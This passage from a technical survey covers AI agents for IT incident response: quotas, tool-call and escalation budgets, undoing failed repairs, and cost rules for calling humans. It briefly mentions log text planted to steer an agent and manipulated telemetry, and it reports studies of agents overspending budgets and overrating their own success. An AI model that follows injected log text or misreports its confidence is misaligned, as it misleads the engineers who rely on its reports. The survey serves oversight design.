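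Most of these controls come from established security practice, and researchers have seldom tested them on operations agents. According to the survey, the attack by Pasquini and colleagues is a direct test of manipulated telemetry in this setting, and much of the other evidence comes from general tool-using agents. The case for keeping the gate outside the model is still strong because it doesn't depend on how well any particular model resists manipulation.

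### Capacity that someone else controls

A capacity shortage involves no attacker, but the agent may be unable to fix it. A **quota** is a supplier's limit on a customer's use, which the supplier can often raise on request. If a cloud region runs short of machines, a higher quota won't help, and the customer has to wait or move elsewhere. When a company builds on someone else's language model, the model's provider may be overloaded or may limit the company's requests.

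When a company reaches its quota, successful requests tend to level off at the ceiling while demand keeps rising. During a shortage of machines, new servers fail to start while existing ones keep working. An agent should compare the company's use with its quota and look for either pattern, even when an error message names the limit, because the message may be misleading about the cause.

Zhao and colleagues list possible causes of failure in services that run a customer's code on demand, including a cap on how many copies of the code may run at once, a quota in another service that the code calls, and the provider's own infrastructure. The customer can usually adjust the cap, but may have to ask someone else about the other two. A restart is rarely an option because the customer has no particular server to restart.

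While it waits, the agent can reduce its own company's demand. With permission, it might pause optional work, such as rebuilding product recommendations, or send some requests to another region. It should also check that the service isn't retrying too often, since rejected requests may count against the quota and make the shortage worse. If more capacity is still needed, someone has to ask the supplier for a larger quota, which may commit the company to spending money. The agent can prepare the request with times, regions, error codes, current use and the explanations it has ruled out.

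### Two investigations at Kiro

Somarouthu's team passes requests from Kiro's users to models from several companies. These models run on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's model-hosting service, so their capacity comes from another part of Amazon. The agent can read the team's AWS accounts but not change them.

In the Sunday-morning incident, the agent took 13 minutes and 35 seconds to narrow the possible causes to two, a production bug and capacity scaling. The on-call engineer could tell it to address the bug or to file the escalation, so the agent had not settled who needed to act. A shortlist is still useful at 2:30 a.m., but the time taken to produce one isn't comparable to the time taken to confirm a cause.

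A week earlier, an alarm on another new model had looked like a shortage affecting the whole model. The agent used request numbers to match each error with the record of where the request had gone. It found that 96.5% of the errors came from two **cells**, which are separate groups of servers that each handle part of the traffic. Somarouthu writes that the remaining cells had no errors, which leaves 3.5% of the errors unexplained, possibly because some had no matching record.

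A shortage across the whole model should have affected every cell, so this pattern pointed to uneven quotas. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose ten cells each receive 80 requests a second. Eight have a quota of 115 and two have a quota of only 40:

$$\text{total quota} = 8 \times 115 + 2 \times 40 = 1{,}000$$

$$\text{share rejected} = \frac{2 \times (80 - 40)}{10 \times 80} = 10\%$$

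The model has capacity for 1,000 requests a second and receives 800, yet it rejects one in ten because two small cells have too little quota for their traffic. Someone might dismiss the alarm after checking only the totals, or ask for more capacity after checking only the errors. The right fix is to divide the existing quota evenly or move some traffic away from the two small cells.

The agent checked the quota theory using only its read access and exposed a hidden bug in a system that Kiro depends on. It could not have repaired that system, but it could give the system's owners a much more specific report than a complaint about capacity.

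The two cases show that an agent can produce a useful diagnosis without any power to fix the problem, but not how often it does so. They are a company's account of its own product, with no comparison to similar incidents that engineers handled without the agent. Somarouthu says an engineer could have done the second analysis, but not in the middle of an incident on a weekend night, which is plausible but untested.

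The agent may also depend on the servers it investigates, because it is a version of Kiro's own command-line tool, whose requests normally travel through them. The team can switch the agent to another model, and it sends difficult judgments to models from three providers, but neither measure would help if those servers failed and the agent had no other way to reach a model.

### Facts that should bring in a specialist early

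An agent doesn't need a finished diagnosis to know that an incident belongs with someone else. The sources above suggest several early signs.

| What the agent finds | Whom to call | Why not wait |
|---|---|---|
| A login, new account or change of permissions that nobody can explain | Security | The attacker may have other ways in, and the usual repairs could give the investigation away |
| Deleted logs, or telemetry from one machine that contradicts itself | Security | The agent's further queries may return false evidence |
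| Text in a log that recommends an action or addresses the reader | Security | Someone may be trying to steer the agent |
| Signs of intrusion on a system that holds customer data | Security and lawyers | The company may have a legal duty to notify people |
| Use that has levelled off at a quota | Whoever can ask the supplier for more | No repair inside the service will raise the ceiling |
| New servers that won't start while old ones run normally | The cloud provider | The evidence and the repair are both on the provider's side |
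| Errors concentrated in a few cells while total use is normal | Whoever divides up the quota | More capacity may go to the wrong place |

None of these facts is conclusive, since an unexplained login may be a colleague working late and a full disk may have caused a gap in the logs. But an unnecessary call to the security team only takes up some of a specialist's time, while restarting a compromised machine can permanently destroy evidence. An agent should therefore stop taking write actions on the affected machines as soon as it has a credible sign of intrusion, even if a breakdown still seems more likely. At Cloudflare, pursuing the attack theory delayed the search for the real cause, so it is better for the security team to investigate an attack while the agent keeps testing the ordinary explanations with safe reads.

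An agent should request more capacity early, because the supplier may take hours to answer. Before asking, it should find out what is using the existing capacity. The requests behind Anthropic's New Year's Eve errors came from accounts that Claude judged to be fraudulent, and a company that bought more capacity to serve accounts like those would be paying for the fraud.

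## Limits on tool calls, time and actions

Many incidents show no early sign that they need a specialist, so the agent keeps investigating. Each further query may look reasonable even when the investigation is getting nowhere. Lu and colleagues found that their agent queried for longer before wrong answers than before right ones. The owner therefore needs to decide in advance how many tool calls and how much time an agent may use before it must hand the incident over.

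A **tool-call budget** is the maximum number of tool calls an agent may make in one investigation. An **escalation budget** is a limit on tool calls, tokens, time, risk or attempted fixes. When the agent reaches that limit, it must escalate, meaning hand the incident or a decision within it to a human. The term "escalation budget" has no settled definition, and readers could easily mistake it for a cap on how often the agent may call people. The obligation to escalate is important because a cap that only stops the agent can leave nobody working on the incident.

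### The four parts of a budget

Bilal and colleagues write the budget as a list of four limits:

$$B = (B^{\text{tool}},\ B^{\text{tok}},\ B^{\text{time}},\ B^{\text{risk}})$$

They cover tool calls, tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes), time and risk. For the first three, a program adds up what the agent has used and compares the totals with the limits:

$$\sum_i c_i \le B^{\text{tool}}, \qquad \sum_i \ell_i \le B^{\text{tok}}, \qquad \sum_i \Delta t_i \le B^{\text{time}}$$

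Here $c_i$ is how much step $i$ counts toward the tool-call limit, $\ell_i$ is the number of tokens it used and $\Delta t_i$ is how long it took. If every call counts as 1, the first limit is the number of calls. An owner could instead count reading a service's status as 1 and searching a week of logs as 10, because the search puts far more load on the logging system.

| Part | What it protects against | What it can miss |
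|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Endless searching, and overloading the telemetry systems | A single call that returns a huge amount of data |
| Tokens | A large bill, and more text than the model can use well | A slow investigation that reads little |
| Time | Customers waiting while nobody qualified is at work | Damage done in the first minute |
| Risk | A change that breaks a policy or a safety condition | Harm that the estimate of risk left out |

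Results from SREGym show why limits on tokens and time can't replace each other. Codex used the most tokens, about two million per run without noise, but it was the fastest, taking 376 seconds on average to finish a repair. STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 used fewer tokens per run with noise (464,000) than without it (812,000). But it took longer with noise, and Clark and colleagues found that it often reached the 30-minute limit. A limit of one million tokens would have stopped many of Codex's quick runs but few of STRATUS's slow ones.

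The risk limit works differently because it applies to each proposed change:

$$\Pr(\text{the change breaks a policy or safety condition}) \le \epsilon$$

Even when the risk of each change is limited, the total risk grows with the number of changes. If an agent makes ten independent changes, each with a 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 10%. To keep the total risk below 5% over at most five changes, an owner can set the per-change limit $\epsilon$ at about 1%.

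The probability of a violation should be measured rather than taken from the agent's own confidence. Bilal and colleagues want testers to estimate it on a stated set of incidents, with an independent check for violations. This takes a lot of testing, because even 300 changes without a violation would only show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1%. The test incidents also have to resemble the real ones, so the estimate is least reliable for incidents nobody has met before.

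Bilal and colleagues' survey proposes enforcing the budget with a program that updates the counters before each call. If the agent exceeds a limit, the program stops it and escalates, passing on the record of calls and results so far. No one has evaluated this design, and it would fail to stop an agent that keeps producing empty plans, because that agent makes no tool calls and the call counter never increases. A clock that runs independently of the agent would catch this loop.

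The agent must also be able to escalate after it has used up the rest of its allowance. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, allows 150 actions, shows the agent how many remain, and still permits one closing call at the limit. An operations agent could similarly keep one call in reserve for paging the engineer. If that call fails, something other than the agent should raise the alarm.

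### Separate limits for repairs and for groups of agents

A single limit on tool calls counts a log search the same as a restart. Under a limit of 50, an agent could make 45 reads and have too few calls left to repair the service and check the result, or it could make ten reads and then try a dozen repairs. Separate limits on reads and repairs prevent both problems. An owner might allow 40 reads before the first repair and then two repair attempts. An attempt is one planned repair plus the checks that follow, however many commands that takes. The checks need their own allowance, or the agent may change the service and have no calls left to see what happened.

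As well as a limit on each incident, the company needs a shared limit on calls and changes across all its agents, because one failure can set off many investigations. If a login service fails and takes 20 other services with it, 20 agents may start investigating. If each is allowed 50 calls and two repair attempts, together they could send 1,000 queries to a logging system that is already strained and attempt 40 repairs, some of which may conflict. The shared limit should cover all work on the same incident, since otherwise an agent could get more calls and changes by starting a helper or opening a second ticket.

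The agents that start first may use up a shared budget. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem for models that answer questions using a search engine or a calculator. When a fixed number of calls must cover many questions, the best policy is to use them where the tool would improve the answer most. When the models' own choices were taken in order of arrival, the calls often went to other questions. A simple precaution for operations is to reserve part of the shared budget for severe incidents, so that alarms from test servers can't use up the tokens needed during a payment outage.

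### When another call is worth making

A fixed limit is a rough substitute for a judgment that the agent would ideally make at every step. It should continue while the expected benefit exceeds the cost, including the cost of delay:

$$p \times (\text{benefit of solving the incident}) > (\text{price of the calls}) + (\text{cost of the delay})$$

$p$ is the chance that the next calls will solve the incident. Calls already made matter only as evidence about $p$. Judging a batch of calls together usually makes sense, because a first query may only help the agent decide where to send the second.

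The rule becomes simpler if only the length of the outage counts. Suppose the next batch of calls takes $t$ minutes and a human would need $H$ minutes to restore the service. If the agent escalates now, the outage lasts another $H$ minutes. If it continues and then escalates on failure, the expected length is $t + (1-p)H$. Continuing is better when

$$p > \frac{t}{H}$$

If a batch of calls takes ten minutes and a human would need 40, the agent should continue only if its chance of success is above 25%. The formula assumes that the human starts from scratch and that the agent's calls do no harm. It leaves out the price of the calls and the value of letting an engineer sleep.

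More evidence can make an answer worse, as happened when agents considered the right cause and then dropped it. Wu and colleagues had the model GPT-OSS-120B answer 500 questions with and without a web search. Searching improved 44% of the answers that were poor or middling without it, but worsened 32% of those that were already good. The models in the study were also unreliable at judging when they needed a tool. Even GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 when it decided for itself, compared with 0.94 for a policy that knew in hindsight which searches would help.

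No real policy has that hindsight, and a single search is much simpler than an incident. Still, the result is a reason not to leave the stopping decision entirely to the model. The researchers did somewhat better with small separate programs trained to read a model's internal state and estimate whether it needed help. These programs improved the use of a limited number of calls in all six open models they tested. Predicting whether a particular call would help was harder.

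### A limit that suits the average incident

An invented example shows how unfamiliar incidents complicate the choice of a limit. Suppose 90% of a company's incidents are familiar and 10% are novel. With 25 calls, its agent solves 80% of the familiar ones and 20% of the novel ones. With 50 calls, it solves 95% and 30%. Out of 1,000 incidents, this gives:

| | Familiar | Novel | All |
|---|---|---|---|
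| Incidents | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Solved within 25 calls | 720 | 20 | 740 |
| Still open after 25 calls | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Solved by the next 25 calls | 135 | 10 | 145 |
| Still open after 50 calls | 45 | 70 | 115 |

An incident starts with a 10% chance of being novel. Bayes' rule gives the chance once the agent has made 25 calls without solving it:

$$\Pr(\text{novel} \mid \text{open after 25}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 31\%$$

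After 50 calls it is 70 out of 115, or 61%. An agent's lack of progress is therefore evidence that the incident is novel, even if nothing in the telemetry looks unusual.

The second batch of 25 calls solves 145 of the 260 open incidents (56%), including 75% of the familiar ones but only 12.5% of the novel ones. An owner who looks at the combined figure will set the limit at 50 calls, and 70 novel incidents will then go through another 25 calls and still be unsolved. Setting the limit by the average therefore delays human work on novel incidents, where people most need to start early.

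The ten-minute batch and the 40-minute human show how much time is at stake:

| Incident open after 25 calls | Chance that the next 25 calls solve it | Expected further outage if the agent continues | If it escalates now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be familiar | 75% | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Known to be novel | 12.5% | 45 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Not known | 56% | 28 minutes | 40 minutes |

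If the agent can't tell novel incidents from familiar ones, it should continue. A company that wants a shorter limit for novel incidents needs a way to recognise them. With these numbers, escalating at 25 calls is better than continuing only when the incident is at least 80% likely to be novel. To raise the probability from 31% to 80%, a warning sign would have to be nine times as common among the open novel incidents as among the open familiar ones. A weak match with past cases may well not be that strong a sign.

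The answer also depends on how quickly engineers can restore the service. If an engineer could do it in 15 minutes, the agent would need a success rate of at least 67% for continuing to be worthwhile. It should then escalate any incident still open after 25 tool calls unless it knows the incident is familiar. A team with quick engineers on shift during working hours could therefore reasonably set a lower limit then than at night.

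### What larger budgets achieved in experiments

Raising a limit has no effect if the agent stops before reaching it. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro hard research questions to answer using the web. They set equal limits on searches and page visits, and counted how much of each limit the agent used.

| Limit for each tool | Correct answers | Searches per question | Cost per question |
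|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 9.9 cents |
| 10, with the remaining budget shown | 12.8% | 8.48 | 6.8 cents |

When the limit rose from 30 to 100, the agent made only half a search more on average. It usually stopped because it had found an answer it considered good enough or was stuck. The small rise in accuracy may be partly luck, because the 12.6% figure has a margin of error of 1.2 points.

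In the last row, a small add-on showed the agent how much of each budget it had used and how much was left after every tool result. With this reminder and a limit of ten, the agent did about as well as it had with a limit of 100 and no reminder. Liu and colleagues also saw gains with two other models.

An operations team should take some care when copying the add-on. Its reminder includes the line "Make the best use of the available resources", which might encourage an agent to keep searching during an outage when it should escalate. The team could reword the line to say that it is fine to leave calls unused.

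Setting the limit on tool calls too low can make an agent much less accurate. In *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs*, Dragic, Rio and Ifrah (2026) tested an agent on 258 questions about a fictional bicycle factory, whose rules and records were stored as a network of linked items and tables. They tried limits from 10 to 50 calls and warned the agent when it had used about 80% of them. With a limit of 10, the agent answered 63.6% of the questions correctly and ran out of calls on 118. With a limit of 30, it ran out on 11. Accuracy rose steeply as the limit increased to about 30, then levelled off. At that point, the agent used an average of about 13 turns per question.

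The plateau is well above the average because a minority of questions need far more calls than the rest. A limit set at the average would cut many of these off. Where the plateau falls depends on the questions and agent tested, so the figure of 30 can't be used to set the limit for incidents.

With a limit of ten calls, the factory agent ran out on 118 of 258 questions and had to answer anyway, whereas an operations agent could hand those cases to a human. At least 24 of the 118 answers must have been correct, because the agent got 164 questions right in total and finished only 140 voluntarily. An agent can therefore have the right answer before it finishes investigating, so it should include its best guess when it hands over, marked as a guess.

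Longer runs can also lower accuracy. *PAAC* (2026), a study of agents split between a user's device and the cloud, found that extra steps helped less and less and sometimes slightly lowered accuracy, probably because they gave the agent more chances to overturn a correct conclusion. None of these three studies involved a running service. They make it plausible that operations agents also reach a plateau, but they don't show where it is.

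### Reads and repair attempts in SREGym

SREGym reports how many reads agents made in operations tasks, though Clark and colleagues capped time and did not vary the number of calls. Agents averaged about 19 to 28 reads with Kubernetes's command-line tool before changing anything. Codex made the fewest and STRATUS with Kimi K2.5 the most. Noise added 1.5 to 2.8 reads, depending on the combination of agent and model. Most reads listed the state of components or printed their logs, and the counts leave out queries sent through other tools. A limit of 25 total calls would have stopped many of these runs about when the agent was ready to try a repair.

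After the first repair, the number of attempts might reveal a wrong diagnosis. SREGym does not tell the agent whether its diagnosis was right, so a repair that fails is one of the few corrections it gets. The counts cover STRATUS alone:

| Model in STRATUS | Noise | Attempts after a right diagnosis | Attempts after a wrong one | Reads during repair, right diagnosis | Reads during repair, wrong diagnosis |
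|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | No | 1.88 | 3.82 | 17.3 | 66.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 1.55 | 1.61 | 13.2 | 21.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | No | 1.79 | 1.90 | 19.3 | 26.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Yes | 1.56 | 1.51 | 16.4 | 21.2 |

Only the first row suggests that the diagnosis is probably wrong after two failed attempts, which would be a reason to escalate at that point. With noise, or with the weaker model, STRATUS made about the same number of attempts whether its diagnosis was right or wrong, though with noise it may have run out of time before it could try again. The number of reads during the repair separates right from wrong diagnoses a little better, but it too depends heavily on the model and the conditions.

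Stopping after two attempts could also prevent some successful repairs. Without noise, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 still repaired 61.5% of the failures it had misdiagnosed, and the extra attempts presumably helped. With noise, when it made fewer attempts, it repaired 44.3%. But a failed repair in SREGym harms no one, because the customers are simulated. In production, each attempt adds a risk of harm, so the right number of attempts is probably lower than the number that scores best in a test.

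### Undoing a failed repair and trying again

Undo-and-retry, which Clark and colleagues credit for STRATUS's high mitigation rate, generally has four steps:

1. Record the present state of whatever the repair will change.
2. Make the change.
3. Check whether the service is healthier than before.
4. Keep the change if it worked. Otherwise restore the recorded state and try a different repair from there.

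Suppose an agent blames the slow payment service on too little memory and raises the limit, which doesn't help. It then shortens a timeout, and finally moves the service to another machine. Unless the agent undoes each failed change before trying the next, the third attempt runs on a service with a raised memory limit and a shortened timeout, either of which could cause new problems. Undoing each failed change lets every attempt start from the same state, so its result is a cleaner test of one explanation. It also lets an engineer who takes over see the original fault without three leftover changes.

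Retrying helps only if the next attempt differs from the last. An agent that sticks with a wrong diagnosis may try several versions of the same useless repair, which is another reason to limit attempts even when each can be undone.

Some actions cannot be undone. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from failed actions, sorts tasks into three classes. Creating a release tag in a code repository is reversible. Switching traffic to a new version of a service is compensatable, meaning a second action can offset it but not fully erase it. Paging an engineer urgently is irreversible. Restarting a server is also irreversible if its memory held evidence. Undo is therefore more useful to some agents than to others. STRATUS's most common write action was editing a setting, which an agent can change back, while Claude Code and Codex mostly restarted things.

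A repair that spans several systems is harder to undo. An agent may edit files, insert a row in a database, change a configuration and call an outside web service, and each of these systems keeps old versions in its own way or not at all. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving every task an identifier and recording each tool call under it. To abort a task, a coordinating program would restore saved versions where they exist and run compensating actions otherwise. If other agents are working on the same service, the program must not reverse their changes. The paper treats this as an open research problem. STRATUS's guarantee avoids it by assuming that nothing else changes the service at the same time.

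Sometimes an agent can't tell whether its action took effect. In UndoBench's final set of tests, a failure occurs after the change is made but before the agent receives confirmation. An agent that repeats the call might add a second row to a ledger or page someone twice. The agent should first inspect the service and repeat the action only if the change is missing.

Restoring the old configuration may not restore the service. If a failed repair sets off a retry storm, undoing the repair removes the trigger but doesn't stop the overload. The agent therefore has to check the service's health after an undo, just as it does after a repair. If the service is worse than it was before the first repair attempt, the agent should escalate to a human, even if it has budget left.

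### Choosing and enforcing the numbers

A team can estimate the effect of different limits without rerunning its agent for each one. *SWE-smith* (2025) did this for a coding agent by running it once with a limit of 75 steps and recording the step at which each successful run finished. The paper assumed that a run finishing at step 40, for example, would have failed under any lower limit. Counting the successes up to each step gives a curve of problems solved against steps allowed.

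An operations team could replace the invented percentages above with measured ones by drawing one such curve for incidents that matched a runbook and another for those that did not. The curves would be approximate, because an agent that knows its limit may work differently when the limit is tight. Incidents that an engineer took over halfway also need separate treatment, since nobody knows when the agent would have finished. The second curve will have few data points for rare incidents.

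The average number of tool calls is a poor basis for a limit. Most of the coding agent's failed runs ended only when they reached the limit on steps or cost, so raising the limit also raised the average. A vendor's figure for calls per incident is therefore of little use unless the vendor also states the limit that applied and gives separate averages for solved and unsolved incidents.

An agent that has been told its limit may still exceed it. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave agents a strict monetary budget and tools with different prices. Strong models often overspent through repeated retries and fruitless exploration, even though they saw the remaining budget after every call. More advanced reasoning models stayed within budget more often, but became so cautious that they solved far fewer tasks than they could have. A program outside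 the model should therefore track spending and refuse any call that would exceed the limit.

The same researchers built a planner that looks ahead. Before each call, it simulates the rest of the agent's plan and estimates what the plan will cost, allowing for retries. If a step costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $\rho$ on each try, its expected cost is

$$\frac{c}{\rho}$$

A log search that uses two units of the budget and has a one-in-four chance of finding what the agent wants therefore counts as eight units. If the whole plan won't fit in the remaining budget, the planner blocks the call and asks for a plan that uses less. The researchers tested this on general tool-using tasks. In an incident, an agent with no plan that fits the budget could escalate at once, while it still has calls left to confirm its main findings for the engineer.

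## Deciding when to call a human, and handing over

An agent that escalates only when its budget runs out may keep customers waiting for help that a human could have given much sooner. It can also do serious damage well within its budget. Owners therefore need triggers that can fire earlier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide to building agents, puts three triggers into one rule. The agent escalates if

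$$p < \tau \quad \text{or} \quad \text{the action is irreversible} \quad \text{or} \quad \text{cost} > \text{budget}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated chance of success and $\tau$ is a threshold that the owner sets. The owner can also take into account disagreement between models and signs that the incident is unfamiliar.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Spent budget | Long investigations that are getting nowhere | A quick, confident mistake |
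| Low confidence | Cases where the agent can tell that its evidence is weak | Mistakes the agent is sure about |
| Disagreement between models | Evidence that can be read in several ways | Mistakes that the models share |
| Signs of novelty | Incidents with no close match in the records | A familiar alarm with a new cause |
| A kind of action that always needs approval | Dangerous changes, however confident the agent is | Harm from permitted actions or from waiting, and approvals given without checking |

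Using all five triggers covers more failures but also causes more false alarms. If each trigger independently fired needlessly on 5% of incidents, at least one would do so on $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%, of incidents.

Bilal and colleagues propose further stop rules that a program can enforce without relying on the model's reported confidence. The agent stops if required evidence is missing, a gate rejects its change, or its observations keep contradicting each other. In the payment incident, for example, the owner could forbid a restart until the agent has memory readings for the new release.

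### The cost rule

Whether an agent should act alone depends on how much a mistake would cost as well as how likely it is. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent's action is right, $L$ the loss if it is wrong, and $H$ the cost of calling a human, including the delay. An agent that acts alone has an expected loss of $(1-p)L$. If it escalates, and the human avoids the loss, the company pays only $H$. Acting alone is therefore cheaper when

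$$(1-p)L < H \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad p > 1 - \frac{H}{L}$$

Suppose a wrong action would cost $50,000. Calling an engineer costs $1,000, which consists of $200 for the engineer's time and $800 for 20 more minutes of disruption at $40 a minute. The agent should act alone only if its chance of being right exceeds

$$1 - \frac{1{,}000}{50{,}000} = 98\%$$

The rule comes from research on classification with a **reject option**, in which a program may decline to answer. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to C.-K. Chow in 1957. Under Chow's rule, the program declines whenever the probability that its best answer is correct falls below one minus the ratio of the cost of declining to the cost of an error. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) apply the same reasoning to language-model agents. They prove that $1 - H/L$ is the only threshold that minimises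 expected cost if the agent's estimate of $p$ is accurate.

The threshold depends on the action. If a wrong restart would cost only $800, less than calling the engineer, the agent should try the restart however unsure it is. If a wrong database change could cost $1 million, the agent needs to be more than 99.9% sure. Hardly any estimate of $p$ is that reliable, so it makes sense to require approval for such changes every time.

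An agent only needs to know whether $p$ is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains this for Chow's rule. But even showing that $p$ is above a 98% threshold, with 95% confidence, would take about 149 comparable cases in a row without a mistake, and few companies will ever have that many comparable novel incidents.

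The rule also assumes that the human avoids the loss, which is generous when nobody has seen the fault before. Research on **learning to defer** drops this assumption. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a program on samples of an expert's own decisions, so it can take the expert's mistakes into account when choosing whether to defer. If the human is right with probability $q$, and a human mistake costs as much as an agent's, acting alone is cheaper when

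$$(1-p)L < H + (1-q)L \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad p > q - \frac{H}{L}$$

If $q$ is 90%, the threshold in the example falls from 98% to 88%. On a truly new fault, $q$ may be even lower, especially if engineers are out of practice because agents handle the ordinary cases. But an engineer can also call colleagues and use permissions that the agent lacks, so an owner shouldn't estimate $q$ from the first engineer's knowledge alone.

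### Confidence on novel incidents

The cost rule is only as good as the estimate of $p$. Suppose the agent reports 98% on a novel incident, so acting alone appears to carry an expected loss of $1,000, the same as calling the engineer. If such reports are right only 60% of the time on novel incidents, the true expected loss is

$$(1 - 0.60) \times \$50{,}000 = \$20{,}000$$

An overall check of the agent's **calibration**, meaning how closely its stated confidence matches its success rate, could miss this problem. Suppose the agent reports 98% confidence on each of 1,000 incidents. It handles all 950 familiar ones correctly, but only 30 of the 50 novel ones. Its overall success rate is 98%, so its calibration looks perfect, even though it succeeds on only 60% of novel incidents.

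| Who handles what | Calls to a human | Wrong actions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent handles everything | 0 | 20 | $1,000,000 |
| Humans handle everything | 1,000 | 0 | $1,000,000 |
| Humans handle the 50 novel incidents | 50 | 0 | $50,000 |
| Humans handle whatever an imperfect novelty alarm flags | 135 | 4 | $335,000 |

The imperfect alarm in the last row flags 80% of novel incidents and wrongly flags 10% of familiar ones. More than two-thirds of its calls are unnecessary, but it still cuts the cost by about two-thirds because a call costs much less than a mistake.

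This is a reason to keep the novelty check separate from the agent's confidence. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish between declining a case because it is ambiguous and declining it because it is too unlike the training data. A separate filter can check for unfamiliar cases before they reach the model, so the model's overconfidence doesn't affect it. But the filter usually can't detect ambiguity, because that requires information from the model, and a check for ambiguity is only as good as the model's measure of confidence. The filter would also let through an incident like Anthropic's lost KV cache, where ordinary-looking graphs had an unusual cause.

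Measurements of agents' confidence are discouraging. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 coding tasks. A second agent running on the same model then reviewed each finished attempt and estimated its chance of being correct.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
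| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

The researchers also asked for estimates during the work, when an agent could still have called a human. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter point, but it fell slightly more in successful runs than in failed ones. A rule to call a human when confidence was low at that stage would have done so in successful runs as well as failed ones.

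Reviewing agents overrated failed attempts less often when asked to find bugs than when asked to judge whether the work was correct. The share of failed attempts they gave at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the change lowered all estimates by about the same amount, so a team could have done at least as well by using past results to correct the original estimates. However, that correction assumes that new cases resemble old ones, which isn't true of a novel incident.

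These are coding tasks, and newer models may be better calibrated, but overconfidence isn't limited to coding. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five agent benchmarks, whichever of three methods was used to estimate its confidence. Across five models, success rates were slightly lower with the methods that asked for more detail about uncertainty (27.0% for the most detailed and 28.6% for the simplest). Neither study measured confidence on operational incidents, so a team would have to test its own agent, with separate figures for familiar and novel cases.

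### Applying the rule is easier than estimating p

Models also differ in how they act on the same level of confidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on questions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases, then let it act or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the rule was about 53% accurate, while GPT-5-nano did so when it was about 91% accurate. Replacing one model with another from the same family could therefore greatly change how often an agent calls for help, even with the same instructions.

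In a further test, a mistake counted as four times as bad as an escalation, so the right threshold was 75%. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, made the better choice in 62.0% of cases. Telling it this weighting raised the figure only to 63.9%, but also letting it reason at length raised it to 78.8%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained the model on worked examples of the calculation. After that, it almost always made the better choice, even on a kind of decision left out of the training. When they stopped telling it the accuracy, its score fell to about 84%, because it made up accuracy figures for the calculation.

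A program can apply the cost rule without any training, so the owner doesn't need the model to do it. But the rule requires a trustworthy value of $p$, which may not exist for novel incidents. In that case, it is safer to escalate any action with a large $L$ and let the agent try only actions that would do little harm if wrong.

### When models agree on the wrong answer

Kiro's agent puts ambiguous judgments to a "council" of models from three providers and, according to Somarouthu, gathers more evidence if they disagree. This avoids waking an engineer over a question that another log search could settle. But the extra searches need to count against the agent's budget, or it could keep searching for an hour while the models still disagree.

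Agreement is much less informative. The three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested also came from three companies. When the models estimated their chances before starting, they made the same prediction of success or failure in 87% of cases, but that prediction was right in only 13% of those. The models were overconfident in the same cases, so using models from different companies did not make their errors independent.

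When asked to find problems, all three agreed in only 44% of cases, and 38% of those agreements were right. That accuracy is still poor, but the disagreement now revealed some real uncertainty. An operations team could do the same by asking each council member to look for evidence against the proposed diagnosis.

### A successful repair can hide a wrong diagnosis

A service's recovery is a poor guide to whether an agent understood the failure, even though it is the most natural sign that the agent needs no help. In SREGym, agents repaired 22% to 62% of the failures they had misdiagnosed.

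The overall results also show how many successful repairs began with a wrong diagnosis. Without noise, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 repaired the service in 78.5% of runs, but both diagnosed and repaired the failure in only 54.8%. The share of its successful repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis was therefore

$$\frac{78.5 - 54.8}{78.5} \approx 30\%$$

The same calculation for the other agents and conditions gives between 16% and 36%.

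Clark and colleagues found two explanations in the agents' records. Sometimes an agent recognised a symptom and applied a repair that often works for it, without understanding the cause. In other cases, the agent noticed that the failure persisted, formed a new hypothesis and tried again. Those agents may have understood the failure by the end, so these percentages probably overstate how often agents succeed without understanding.

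Agents that had diagnosed the failure correctly still failed to repair it in 11% to 32% of cases, so an agent may need help with the repair even when the engineer has confirmed its diagnosis.

An owner can have the agent check separately whether the service has recovered and whether evidence supports the suspected cause. If the service is healthy but the cause is unconfirmed, the agent could file a ticket for working hours instead of waking anyone. In the payment incident, the agent would write in the ticket that a restart had restored normal speed but memory was climbing again, and estimate when it would fill up. If memory was likely to fill up before morning, the agent should call the engineer right away.

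### How often agents stop to ask

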